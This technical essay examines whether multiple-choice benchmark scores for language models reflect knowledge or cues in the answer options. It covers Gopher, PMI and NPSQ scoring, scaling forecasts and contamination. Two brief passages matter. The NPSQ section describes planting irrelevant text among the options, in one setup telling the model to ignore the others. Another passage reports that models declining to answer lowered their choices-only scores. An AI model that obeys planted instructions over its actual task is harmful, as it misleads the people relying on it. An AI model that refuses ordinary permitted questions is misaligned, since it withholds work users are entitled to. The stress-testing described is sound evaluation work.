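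The experiment did supply an answer-only baseline, which reports on new models had lacked. *Scaling Language Models*, for example, records that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, rose with size in the Gopher family, unlike in earlier models. Rae and colleagues suggested that showing the model the answer choices might have changed the trend, though accuracy also rose with size under the other set-ups they tried. They gave no answer-only baseline. As Chandak and colleagues point out, later work found that picking the odd one out of TruthfulQA's options gives high accuracy without the question. Some of Gopher's improvement on TruthfulQA might therefore also appear without the question, but the published results aren't enough to work out how much.

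### The same comparison in other families

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues repeated the size comparison with the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023. Choices-only accuracy rose with size on HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). The largest model reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, close to the 57.0% that Gopher had reached with four times as many parameters. The match is partly a coincidence, because Gopher's score is zero-shot and uses the likelihood form, while LLaMA-2's comes from a choices-only prompt with ten solved examples.

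For the same reason, the LLaMA-2 results confirm the direction of the Gopher result but don't repeat the measurement. A larger model might do better on a choices-only prompt because it is better at comparing the options, or because it picks up a pattern from the solved examples. It is less likely that smaller models do worse because they fail to follow the format. The main experiments included a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, and over 95% of replies were valid letters in 100 of the 108 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

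A further check by Balepur and colleagues suggests that artefacts explain the scores on HellaSwag better than those on ARC. They trained T5-Large, an older and much smaller model from Google, on the answer options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag, but on ARC it did about as well as always choosing the most common letter. They conclude that LLaMA-2's success on ARC comes from extensive pretraining rather than artefacts in the dataset. That would favour the view that larger models know more, although ARC has little more than a thousand training questions, which may have been too few for T5 to learn any artefacts it contains.

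Companies keep the sizes of their newer commercial models secret, so the nearest equivalent of a size series is a comparison between the cheaper and more expensive versions of one product. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues ran a zero-shot choices-only prompt on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. Without step-by-step reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 45.3% on ARC and 41.7% on MMLU, while the larger Flash scored 50.1% and 46.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 46.4% on ARC without reasoning and 52.9% with it, and GPT-5 reached 55.7%.

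A difference of five points on 1,000 questions is slightly more than chance would usually produce, and the two Gemini results are in the same direction. With reasoning switched on, however, Flash's lead over Flash-Lite on MMLU shrinks to 0.9 points. When Balepur and colleagues replaced their prompt with a standard one from an evaluation library, both models scored lower and Flash led by 2.6 points. They attribute the lower scores mainly to models declining to answer, which their own prompt discouraged by telling models to use "any strategy necessary". A choices-only score therefore depends partly on how often a model answers at all, which need not increase with size. Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports an 18-point difference between Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the same legal exam items with the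 question hidden, but how much of that is due to size is unknown.

### Better models of the same size

Size is only one way to make a language model better. Chizhov and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on HellaSwag in the likelihood form. Their accuracies range from 41% to 69% on the full test and from 32% to 52% with answers only, the latter worked out from the item-by-item breakdown. The two rankings are the same except that the two weakest models on the full test change places when the question is hidden. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 comes first on both.

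The differences among these models must come mostly from their training, and they are about as large as the Gopher family's gain between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters. For seven of the eight models, the share $r$ lies between about 55% and 61%, close to the 57% to 59% of the three largest Gopher models. The exception, at about 41%, is a model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. The pattern also roughly holds when size varies, as in the Qwen 2.5 family, where the answer-only score rises from about 48% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 62% for a 32-billion-parameter model that had extra training to follow instructions.

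This counts against the idea that size in particular makes models sensitive to flaws in a test. On HellaSwag, a model that is better with the question is usually better without it, whatever made it better. But the share varies between models. Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model from Google, has almost the same full accuracy on HellaSwag as Gopher (79.2% against 79.1%) with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Its answer-only accuracy in the tests of Chizhov and colleagues is 64.6%, well above Gopher's 57.0%, which puts its share at 73%. The comparison is rough because the two teams prepared and scored the text separately. On the other benchmarks, Gemma's results follow the same pattern as Gopher's, with 77.1% on PIQA and 49.8% on WinoGrande when the question is hidden.

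Gopher was also far from the highest accuracy a model can reach from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick the right answer without seeing the question, and it reached 87% on held-out HellaSwag questions, higher than Gopher's accuracy *with* the question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the same model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training, where chance is 10%. The rise in the zero-shot baseline with size measures how many more of the differences between right and wrong options larger models notice without being trained to, and Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, still missed many of them.

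## Whether subtracting the baseline isolates knowledge

Li and colleagues recommend measuring common sense by the gap between a model's accuracy and its answer-only baseline, which counts each point of accuracy equally whatever the baseline. But a model that gets 70% of a test right without reading the questions can gain at most 30 points from reading them, compared with 70 points for a model that starts at 30%. The usual correction for guessing on exams subtracts the score expected from guessing, then divides by the points left to gain. On PIQA, the two methods give different answers about whether the largest Gopher model improved on the next largest.

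### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it relies on the options alone, so it scores at its answer-only rate $A$. Its full accuracy is then

$$F = K + (1-K)A$$

and solving for $K$ gives

$$K = \frac{F-A}{1-A}$$

The numerator is the gap, and the denominator is the difference between a perfect score and the baseline. Replacing $A$ with chance accuracy, which is $1/N$ for $N$ options, gives the standard exam correction for guessing. This is equivalent to awarding one point for a right answer and deducting $1/(N-1)$ for a wrong one, so a student who guesses blindly has an expected score of zero. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a version of this rule in its prompts to language models, with no penalty for abstaining. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*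 (2026) also adjusts accuracy for chance when comparing short lists of options with long ones.

Correcting for chance alone would put Gopher's estimated knowledge at 72% on HellaSwag and 61% on PIQA. Using the answer-only baseline instead lowers these estimates to 51% and 27%. The estimates for WinoGrande and Social IQa barely change because their answer-only baselines are close to chance. The table gives $K$ in percent for all six models, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues published.

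| Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 117 million | 6 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| 417 million | 13 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| 7.1 billion | 38 | 25 | 26 | 18 |
| 280 billion | 51 | 27 | 41 | 22 |

The correction changes how the benchmarks compare. The raw gap grew by nearly the same amount on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but $K$ grew by 48 points on HellaSwag and 36 on WinoGrande. The raw gap grew less on PIQA than on Social IQa, but $K$ grew by 21 points on PIQA and 12 on Social IQa.

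Between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, PIQA's raw gap falls from 7.4 points to 7.3, while $K$ rises from about 25% to 27%. $K$ rises because the room above the baseline shrinks from 30.0 points to 26.8, so nearly the same gap is a larger share of it. Either change could be due to chance. Dividing by 0.27 nearly quadruples the sampling error, so if the gap is uncertain by one point, $K$ is uncertain by almost four.

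### What the correction takes for granted

The formula assumes that the questions a model knows are no easier to guess from the options than the ones it doesn't know. To see how much depends on this, let $A_k$ be the model's answer-only accuracy on just the questions it knows. On the other questions, by assumption, it does equally well with and without the question. The whole gap therefore comes from known questions that it would have missed with the question hidden:

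$$F - A = K(1-A_k) \quad\text{so}\quad K = \frac{F-A}{1-A_k}$$

If $A_k$ equals $A$, this is the guessing correction. If $A_k$ is zero, $K$ equals the raw gap. The raw gap is therefore the share of questions a model knows only if the model would get every one of those questions wrong with the question hidden. That is very unlikely, so in this simple model the gap is a lower bound on $K$.

For Gopher on PIQA, the minimum value of $K$ is 7%. If Gopher would get half of the known questions right from the options alone ($A_k$ = 50%), $K$ is 15%, and if it would get 85% of them right, $K$ is 49%. The highest value consistent with the published accuracies is about 80%, Gopher's full accuracy. The apparent progress on PIQA also depends on $A_k$. If $A_k$ is the same for both models, $K$ falls slightly with the gap. $K$ rises only if the larger model would also get a larger share of its known questions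 right from the options alone.

If the knowledge reading is right, $A_k$ is higher than $A$, because a model that knows how suction works can use that fact whether or not it sees the goal. Subtracting the baseline can then hide large differences in knowledge, as an extreme, invented example shows. In a two-option test, every distractor is false whatever the question was, and a model either knows the relevant fact or picks at random. A small model that knows 20% of the facts scores 60% with or without the question, and a large one that knows 80% scores 90% both ways. The gap and the standard $K$ are zero for both models, although the large one knows four times as many facts. Subtraction also removes the contribution of any skill at inferring the missing question, which Balepur and colleagues regard as less of a problem than shallow shortcuts.

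Cues and knowledge can also fall on the same questions for more ordinary reasons. A question about an everyday subject might be easy to answer and also have a clumsy distractor, which again makes $K$ too low. If the clumsy distractors are mostly in questions about obscure subjects, $K$ is too high. The assumption about the remaining questions isn't quite right either, since seeing the question can mislead a model. This lowers full accuracy and makes $K$ too low, though Chizhov and colleagues found few such cases on HellaSwag.

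### Pointwise mutual information

The Gopher paper, which first appeared as *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Understanding in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), also offers researchers an alternative to reporting the gap. They can remove the option's own probability from each score before the model's answer is chosen. The resulting score is called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

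$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

It measures how much more probable the question $x$ makes the option $y$. The table illustrates this with the invented item about hot soup, using products of the token probabilities given earlier. It also includes the carelessly written distractor, whose stray last word is assumed to have a probability of 0.0001 with or without the question.

| Option | Probability with the question | Probability without it | Ratio | PMI |
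|---|---|---|---|---|
| let it cool | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 2,000 | 7.60 |
| ate it | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 3.00 |
| ate it soup | 0.000002 | 0.0000001 | 20 | 3.00 |

The bad grammar makes the distractor ten thousand times less probable in both columns, so this factor cancels out and the PMI stays at 3.00. If the question were hidden, every option would score zero, so the likelihood form of the baseline could do no better than chance.

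Knowledge can cancel out in the same way. Suppose a model gives the right way of separating an egg a probability of 0.001 and the physically impossible way 0.0001 when the goal is hidden. When the goal is shown, these rise to 0.010 and 0.0012. The right solution is now about eight times as likely as the wrong one. But showing the goal multiplied the right solution's probability by 10 and the wrong one's by 12, so PMI is higher for the wrong one. The model's knowledge about suction was already reflected in $p(y)$, so dividing by $p(y)$ removed it from the score.

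### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses PMI for a different reason, arguing that the usual scores understate what models know. One of its examples asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well favour "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Because probabilities must add up to one, any probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", so the right option can lose to a more common phrase. Dividing by $p(y)$ compensates for the rarity of the wording.

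Holtzman and colleagues kept a short lead-in, such as "because" or "the answer is:", when they removed the question. Models are not trained to estimate the probability of a fragment with nothing before it, and their estimates of $p(y)$ varied wildly without one. They tested eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 16 sets of questions. PMI gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model.

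As a check, they also picked the option that was most probable after the lead-in alone. This is an answer-only baseline that uses likelihood without dividing by length. The table compares it with PMI and with picking the most probable option after the full question. COPA is a two-option test of causes and effects, so chance is 50%. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HellaSwag: hidden / shown / PMI | COPA: hidden / shown / PMI |
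|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million | 27.1 / 28.6 / 29.1 | 56.4 / 61.0 / 62.8 |
| GPT-2, 350 million | 29.8 / 32.2 / 32.8 | 55.8 / 67.0 / 70.0 |
| GPT-2, 760 million | 30.9 / 35.0 / 35.1 | 55.6 / 69.8 / 69.4 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 33.1 / 38.4 / 37.8 | 56.0 / 69.0 / 71.6 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 31.1 / 34.5 / 34.2 | 54.8 / 68.4 / 74.4 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 34.7 / 40.8 / 40.0 | 56.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 |
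| GPT-3, 13 billion | 38.8 / 48.8 / 45.8 | 56.6 / 79.2 / 84.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 43.5 / 57.6 / 53.5 | 56.0 / 85.2 / 89.2 |

HellaSwag's hidden-question score also rises with size in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. The rise is 61% as large as the rise in full accuracy in GPT-2, the same share as in the Gopher family, and 54% as large in GPT-3. COPA is more like WinoGrande, with a flat baseline and a steep rise in full accuracy.

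HellaSwag is one of three benchmarks on which PMI did not reliably outperform other scoring rules. The largest GPT-3 scores 53.5% with PMI but 77.2% with the length-normalised rule used for Gopher. Holtzman and colleagues explain that HellaSwag mostly tests whether an ending is coherent in itself, because many wrong endings are on topic but strange. PMI discards that information. Still, accuracy rises by 19 points from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest under PMI, compared with 36 points under the length-normalised rule. Larger models evidently make better use of the context on HellaSwag, even when an ending's own plausibility no longer counts.

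On OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, the options' own probabilities favor wrong answers. With the question hidden, the largest GPT-3 picks the right option 10.6% of the time, well below the 25% expected by chance. With the question shown, its raw accuracy is 33.2%, which is 22.6 points above the baseline but only 8.2 points above chance. Subtracting a below-chance baseline therefore adds to a model's apparent knowledge. PMI raises the full accuracy to 58.0%.

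Holtzman and colleagues also held the baseline at chance without dividing. A COPA item might give "The bar closed because" and offer "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They reversed such items by comparing the probability the model assigns to "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is identical for both options, so neither can win because of its wording alone. Better guessing from the options therefore can't explain the rise in accuracy on the reversed items, from 63.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3. Few benchmarks can be reversed like this, however.

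The explanation that unlisted wordings compete with the listed options for probability is less certain than the accuracies. If this competition were the main problem, moving probability onto the listed options should improve accuracy. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) did this by listing the options in the prompt and adding as little as one solved example, but accuracy did not always improve.

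### How far the scoring rule moves the result

Li and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for a 7-billion-parameter model with the question shown. They compared the length-normalised scoring rule, the same rule without normalisation, and PMI. They also varied the prompt format and whether the model scored the answer alone or the question and answer together.

| Benchmark | Best setting | Worst setting | Difference in points |
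|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 50.8 | 19.7 |
| PIQA | 78.7 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Social IQa | 48.5 | 43.9 | 4.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.0 | 59.7 | 2.3 |

On PIQA, changing the settings moves accuracy by almost as much as the 17.9 points gained by going from the smallest Gopher model to the largest. Li and colleagues changed one kind of setting at a time, so an untested combination could score higher or lower than any they tried. The scoring rule mattered most overall, but on Social IQa, rewriting questions as statements had the largest effect. The length-normalised rule was best on most benchmarks.

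The paper presents these as results for the 7-billion-parameter Gopher model, but that may be a mistake. The same numbers appeared in its first draft, which used a different model of that size, trained on a cleaned web crawl. The best WinoGrande score in the comparison, 62.0%, is also lower than the 64.6% in the main results for the Gopher model. The size of the effect is probably similar for both models, but the exact figures may differ.

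A gap means little unless both accuracies use the same scoring rule. For the largest GPT-3 on HellaSwag, subtracting the hidden-question score of 43.5% gives 14.1 points if the full accuracy uses the same rule, but 33.7 if it is length-normalised. Which rule to use remains an open question, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) treats the question format, score normalisation and final metric as separate decisions. It also notes that a model's accuracy doesn't rise as the right answer becomes more probable until that answer overtakes the others. A gap could therefore stay flat, like PIQA's between the two largest Gopher models, even if the model is improving on questions it still gets wrong.

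### Measuring the question's contribution

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, analyze each decision separately instead of comparing two totals. They split an option's score into the part it gets without the question and the part the question adds. They then take the model's two highest-scoring options and calculate how much each part contributes to the winner's lead. If the part without the question contributes more, they call the decision choice-sensitive.

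In the soup item with the ungrammatical distractor, the length-normalised scores with the question shown are −1.07 for "let it cool" and −4.37 for "ate it soup", a lead of 3.30. With the question hidden, the right option already leads by 1.77, so the question adds only 1.54 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). The decision counts as choice-sensitive because the options contributed more than the question. But the question's 1.54 would have been enough for the right option to win without help from the grammar. A decision can therefore be choice-sensitive even when the right option would have won without the options' contribution.

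Cho and colleagues tested models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. About 50% to 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the models scored each option separately, as in the likelihood form, compared with about 20% to 40% when the prompt listed all the options. Neither dividing by length nor including solved examples reduced choice sensitivity.

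The share generally fell with size in Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, most clearly when the models scored the options separately, though it sometimes rose when the prompt listed the options. The general decline fits poorly with the idea that larger models rely more on the options. Their answer-only scores can rise even as the question accounts for more of the average decision, which is consistent with the growth of $K$ on HellaSwag.

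To take the options' influence out of the score, Cho and colleagues propose the normalised probability shift by the question (NPSQ). For an option $y$, a question $x$ and whatever list of options $C$ is in the prompt, it is

$$\text{NPSQ} = \frac{\log p(y \mid x, C) - \log p(y \mid C)}{-\log p(y \mid C)}$$

The numerator is PMI with the list of options held fixed. The denominator is the largest possible increase, since no probability can exceed one. A score of 1 means the question made the option certain, and a score of 0 means it did not change the option's probability.

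They tested this by replacing one distractor with irrelevant text. When they put "Hello, everyone." among the HellaSwag endings and scored by raw probability, Llama 3.1 8B chose the greeting 93% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. Under NPSQ, it chose the greeting less than 0.2% of the time. NPSQ was less effective when the prompt listed the options and the planted text told the model to ignore the others. In this setup, 27% of MMLU answers switched to the planted option under the usual scoring and 10% under NPSQ. A Mistral model's accuracy dropped noticeably in such tests even with NPSQ.

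Dividing by the largest possible increase also reintroduces some surface cues. In the soup item, "ate it" and "ate it soup" have the same PMI, but their NPSQ scores are 0.43 and 0.19. The second option's bad grammar makes it less probable to begin with, so the same increase is a smaller fraction of the maximum. As Cho and colleagues say, the options do not affect NPSQ when the question is hidden, but they do when it is shown. With letter answers, some models also favour a particular position in the list, and *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* corrects for that separately.

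NPSQ doesn't separate knowledge from cues any better than the gap does. Cho and colleagues break down the MMLU answers of Llama 3.1 8B by whether the options or the question contributed more. When the model scored the options separately, the choice-sensitive answers were right only 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. They were right 60% of the time when the model was given the whole list and replied with a letter. Cues and knowledge may both have contributed to the 60%. NPSQ removes the options' contribution whether it came from cues or knowledge, so it cannot be used to tell how much of that contribution was knowledge.

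## The forecast that scale would fall short, and the scores since

Li and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on the four benchmarks. For three of them, they estimated over 100 trillion parameters, hundreds of times the size of Gopher. Models have since reached human accuracy on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and those that did so on WinoGrande almost certainly had far fewer parameters than estimated. Scores on PIQA and Social IQa have changed much less.

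### A straight line through six models

Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to zero-shot accuracy against the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points to the predicted accuracy. They extended the line until it reached human accuracy, which they took from the benchmarks' papers and leaderboards.

The published accuracies are enough to repeat the calculation. For HellaSwag, where the six models score between 28.0% and 79.1%, the least-squares line for a model with $N$ parameters is

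$$\text{accuracy} = -77.9 + 14.21\,\log_{10} N$$

Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 14 points. Human accuracy is 95%, so

$$\log_{10} N = \frac{95 + 77.9}{14.21} \approx 12.17$$

which makes $N$ about 1.5 trillion. Li and colleagues give 1.4 trillion, and rounding in the published model sizes could account for the difference.

| Benchmark | Points per tenfold increase | Human accuracy (%) | Published forecast (parameters) | Refitted forecast (parameters) |
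|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 14.2 | 95 | 1.4 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| PIQA | 4.8 | 95 | 102 trillion | 99 trillion |
| WinoGrande | 5.7 | 94 | over 2,000 trillion | 2,300 trillion |
| Social IQa | 2.1 | 84 | over 10¹⁸ | about 10²⁷ |

The refitted forecasts agree with the published ones except on Social IQa. At 2.1 points per tenfold increase in parameters, going from Gopher's 50.2% to 84% takes about 16 more tenfold increases, or roughly 10²⁷ parameters. The published forecast of "over 10¹⁸" is true but a billion times too low. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since nobody could build a model of either size.

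The HellaSwag forecast is fragile. Gopher scores 5.7 points below the fitted line because accuracy rose more slowly between the two largest models than between the smaller ones. A line through those two gains 6 points per tenfold increase in parameters and reaches 95% only at about 120 trillion. A straight line also has no ceiling, so the one fitted to all six models passes 100% at just over 3 trillion.

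### Scores since Gopher

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 scores of 95.3% on HellaSwag, equal to human accuracy, and 87.5% on WinoGrande. Both scores are for the base model, before further training made it a chat assistant. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size. The prompt contained solved examples and showed all the options with letters, whereas Gopher's evaluation scored each option separately.

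*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports scores on the other three benchmarks for a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports zero-shot results for two base models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion.

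The highest scores come from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which tested commercial models between March and May 2026. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means the report has no figure.

| Model | Parameters | Solved examples (HellaSwag / WinoGrande) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
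| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 0 / 0 | 79.1 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4 base (2023) | undisclosed | 10 / 5 | 95.3 | 87.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3 405B base (2024) | 405 billion | – | – | 82.2 | 85.6 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash base (2026) | 284 billion | 0 / 0 | 85.7 | 79.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro base (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 0 / 0 | 88.0 | 81.5 | – | – |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking (2026) | undisclosed | 10 / 0 | 94.6 | 94.0 | – | – |
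| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | undisclosed | 10 / 0 | 97.8 | 94.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking (2026) | undisclosed | 10 / 0 | 96.1 | 97.3 | – | – |
| *People* | | | *95* | *94* | *95* | *84* |

The three commercial models answered only 93 HellaSwag and 133 WinoGrande questions, so the margin of error is roughly three to five points. The questions also come from a condensed test that keeps the items most useful for telling models apart, so accuracy on the full benchmarks could differ somewhat. Still, these models are clearly close to human accuracy on both.

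DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the closest to a direct test of the HellaSwag forecast, because it was tested zero-shot and has slightly more than the 1.4 trillion parameters that were supposed to be enough. It scores 88.0%, below the 95.5% that the refitted line gives for its total parameter count. But the forecast was for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and V4-Pro uses only 49 billion per token. For a dense model of that size, the line gives 74.0%, well below V4-Pro's score. On WinoGrande, V4-Pro is above the line by either count.

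The forecasts for PIQA and Social IQa have been more accurate. At 405 billion parameters, the refitted lines give 83.7% on PIQA and 51.3% on Social IQa, and Llama 3 scored about two points higher on each, with 85.6% and 53.7%. On WinoGrande, the line gives 72.4% and Llama 3 scored 82.2%. Gopher scored 57.5% on Social IQa when given 64 solved examples, which is higher than Llama 3's score. The Llama 3 scores are from 2024, and neither DeepSeek nor Wang and colleagues tested PIQA or Social IQa, so more recent models may have moved further from the lines.

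### What the line held fixed

The six Gopher models differ in little besides size. A line through their scores therefore shows the effect of enlarging a model while keeping the same training data, training method and way of asking questions, all of which developers have since changed.

Llama 3 8B shows how much the first two matter. With 8 billion parameters, it scores 75.7% on WinoGrande, the score the refitted line predicts for a model nearly 200 times larger. Solved examples in the prompt can't explain this, because Gopher reached only 74.6% with 64 of them. Meta's larger models also show that increasing size can stop raising scores. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scores 83.5% and the 405-billion-parameter version 82.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

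DeepSeek's models have a similar history. V4-Flash has less than half the parameters of its predecessor, V3.2, but scores within a point of it on both HellaSwag and WinoGrande. DeepSeek attributes this to better data, architecture and training. The amount of training data has also grown. The Gopher models trained on a sample from a corpus of about 2 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion.

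The way questions are asked has changed most for commercial models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT 5.4 scored 81.7% on HellaSwag and 85.4% on WinoGrande with reasoning off, compared with 94.6% and 94.0% with it on. Other runs without reasoning gave 85.5% to 87.1% on HellaSwag, so reasoning probably adds between 7 and 13 points there. GPT 5.4 Thinking answered 94.0% of the WinoGrande items correctly through OpenAI's API but only 75.0% through the ChatGPT website. That 19-point gap is about as large as the gain from the smallest Gopher model to the largest, although OpenAI may not have been running exactly the same model in both places.

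Li and colleagues wrote that increasing size *alone* was unlikely to close the gap with people in the near future. Nothing here contradicts that. They were less successful in suggesting that learning from images or physical interaction might work instead. DeepSeek describes a training corpus of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, yet V4-Pro scores ten points higher than Gopher on WinoGrande.

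### Test questions in the training data

Later models may also have scored higher because they had seen the questions, or the texts behind them, during training. DeepMind had removed heavy overlaps with the test questions from Gopher's training data, so later models could outscore Gopher without having better common sense.

The risk of contamination is greater for HellaSwag and PIQA than for WinoGrande because they draw on existing texts, which training data can include even if it doesn't include the benchmark. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, marks the model's PIQA result with an asterisk because some of the web pages that PIQA's crowd workers had used were in the training data. Crowd workers wrote the WinoGrande sentences from scratch, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination in 1.1%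 of WinoGrande items, compared with 12.4% for HellaSwag.

Meta's estimates of how much Llama 3 gained from contamination are the most detailed for these four benchmarks. An item counts as contaminated if enough of its tokens belong to eight-token sequences that also occur in the training data. The estimated gain is accuracy on the whole benchmark minus accuracy on the clean items.

| Benchmark | Contaminated items | Estimated gain in points (8B / 70B / 405B) |
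|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 / 14.8 / 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 / 7.9 / 8.1 |
| Social IQa | 63% | 2.0 / 2.3 / 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.1 / −0.1 / −0.2 |

Contamination could explain all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's nine-point lead over Gopher if the HellaSwag estimate is right and applies to other models, but the estimates for HellaSwag and PIQA are probably too high. Following the method of *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), Meta set the overlap threshold for each benchmark at the value that gave the largest significant gain, which pushes the estimates upwards. The clean items may also be harder. On PIQA, Meta's figures imply that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model got about 77.5% of the clean items right, three points less than Gopher got on the full benchmark. Harder items are a more likely explanation than Llama 3 knowing less about household objects than Gopher.

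The estimated gain also hardly varies with model size. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so a gain from memory should grow from 8 billion parameters to 405 billion, whereas items that are easier for every model would produce the flat pattern in the table. An earlier analysis by Meta did find growth. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that contamination appeared to have helped on only two tests, one of them HellaSwag, where the 70-billion-parameter model gained more than the 7-billion one. Meta counted 848 of the 10,042 HellaSwag items as contaminated, and the larger model did 7.4 points better on these than on the rest, which raises its overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Estimates of the gain on HellaSwag therefore range from under one point to more than 14, depending on the model and on what counts as contamination.

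GPT-4's HellaSwag score is better protected than most against test questions leaking into the training data. OpenAI measured the 95.3% on questions that HellaSwag's makers keep private. On the public validation set, which OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-4 scored 95.6%. Its training data may still have included the WikiHow articles that many of the questions come from, but it can't have learned the answers from a leaked copy of the test.

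A stricter check is whether a model can recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four open base models a few solved examples and a question, let them keep writing after the answer, and counted the other test items that appeared word for word with their options and correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA this way. None of the four, which included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced any HellaSwag or PIQA items. All four matched between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, but this is weak evidence of a leak because WinoGrande contains pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model that repeats the sentence it has just read with one word changed may happen to write the other sentence in the pair. A model that can't recite an item may still have seen it, since it can remember an answer without being able to reproduce the whole question.

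The 2026 commercial models lack similar checks on these benchmarks, and WinoGrande's public questions have been online since 2019. GPT 5.4 scored nearly nine points lower on WinoGrande without reasoning, which is some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers would gain little from reasoning.

### Which gains the options could explain

The rise on WinoGrande is harder to attribute to cues in the options, because the answer-only baseline stayed at about chance from the smallest Gopher model to Gemma 3 12B in 2025. The models' accuracy must therefore come from the rest of the sentence, and contamination seems to have added little. The climb from 71% to about 94% is good evidence that newer models make better use of context. Some of it could still come from word associations that an answer-only baseline cannot detect, because models can exploit them only when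 they see the whole sentence.

A high score on HellaSwag is much weaker evidence. The small Qwen model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the endings alone reached 87%, so a model could in principle nearly match DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 88.0% without reading the context. The commercial models' scores of 95% to 98% are harder to reach that way, though 87% is one small model's result, not an upper limit. Dividing HellaSwag's later gains as the Gopher results allow would require answer-only baselines for the newer models, but their developers' reports list only accuracy with the question shown.

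## What models do when they answer without the question

A choices-only score shows that a model found something useful in the options, but not what it found. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues investigated this by changing the prompt and measuring the effect on accuracy. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, a 2025 follow-up by Balepur and colleagues, examines the reasoning that newer models write before they answer.

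The 2024 study tested four open models on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU with the question hidden. The models were LLaMA-2 (70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion), Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Always choosing the letter that is most often correct, known as the majority baseline, gives an accuracy slightly above 25%. The models did significantly better than this in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 33 points for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag.

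### Remembering the answer

If a benchmark leaks into the training data, a model might have memorized the correct letters. To test for this, Balepur and colleagues showed the question but removed everything that distinguishes one option from another. One prompt listed the correct option four times, under A, B, C and D. Another left all four options blank, and a third had no list. The model had to reply with a letter each time, and only a model that had seen the item before was likely to beat the majority baseline. Across all the models and benchmarks, a model beat that baseline once, by a small margin.

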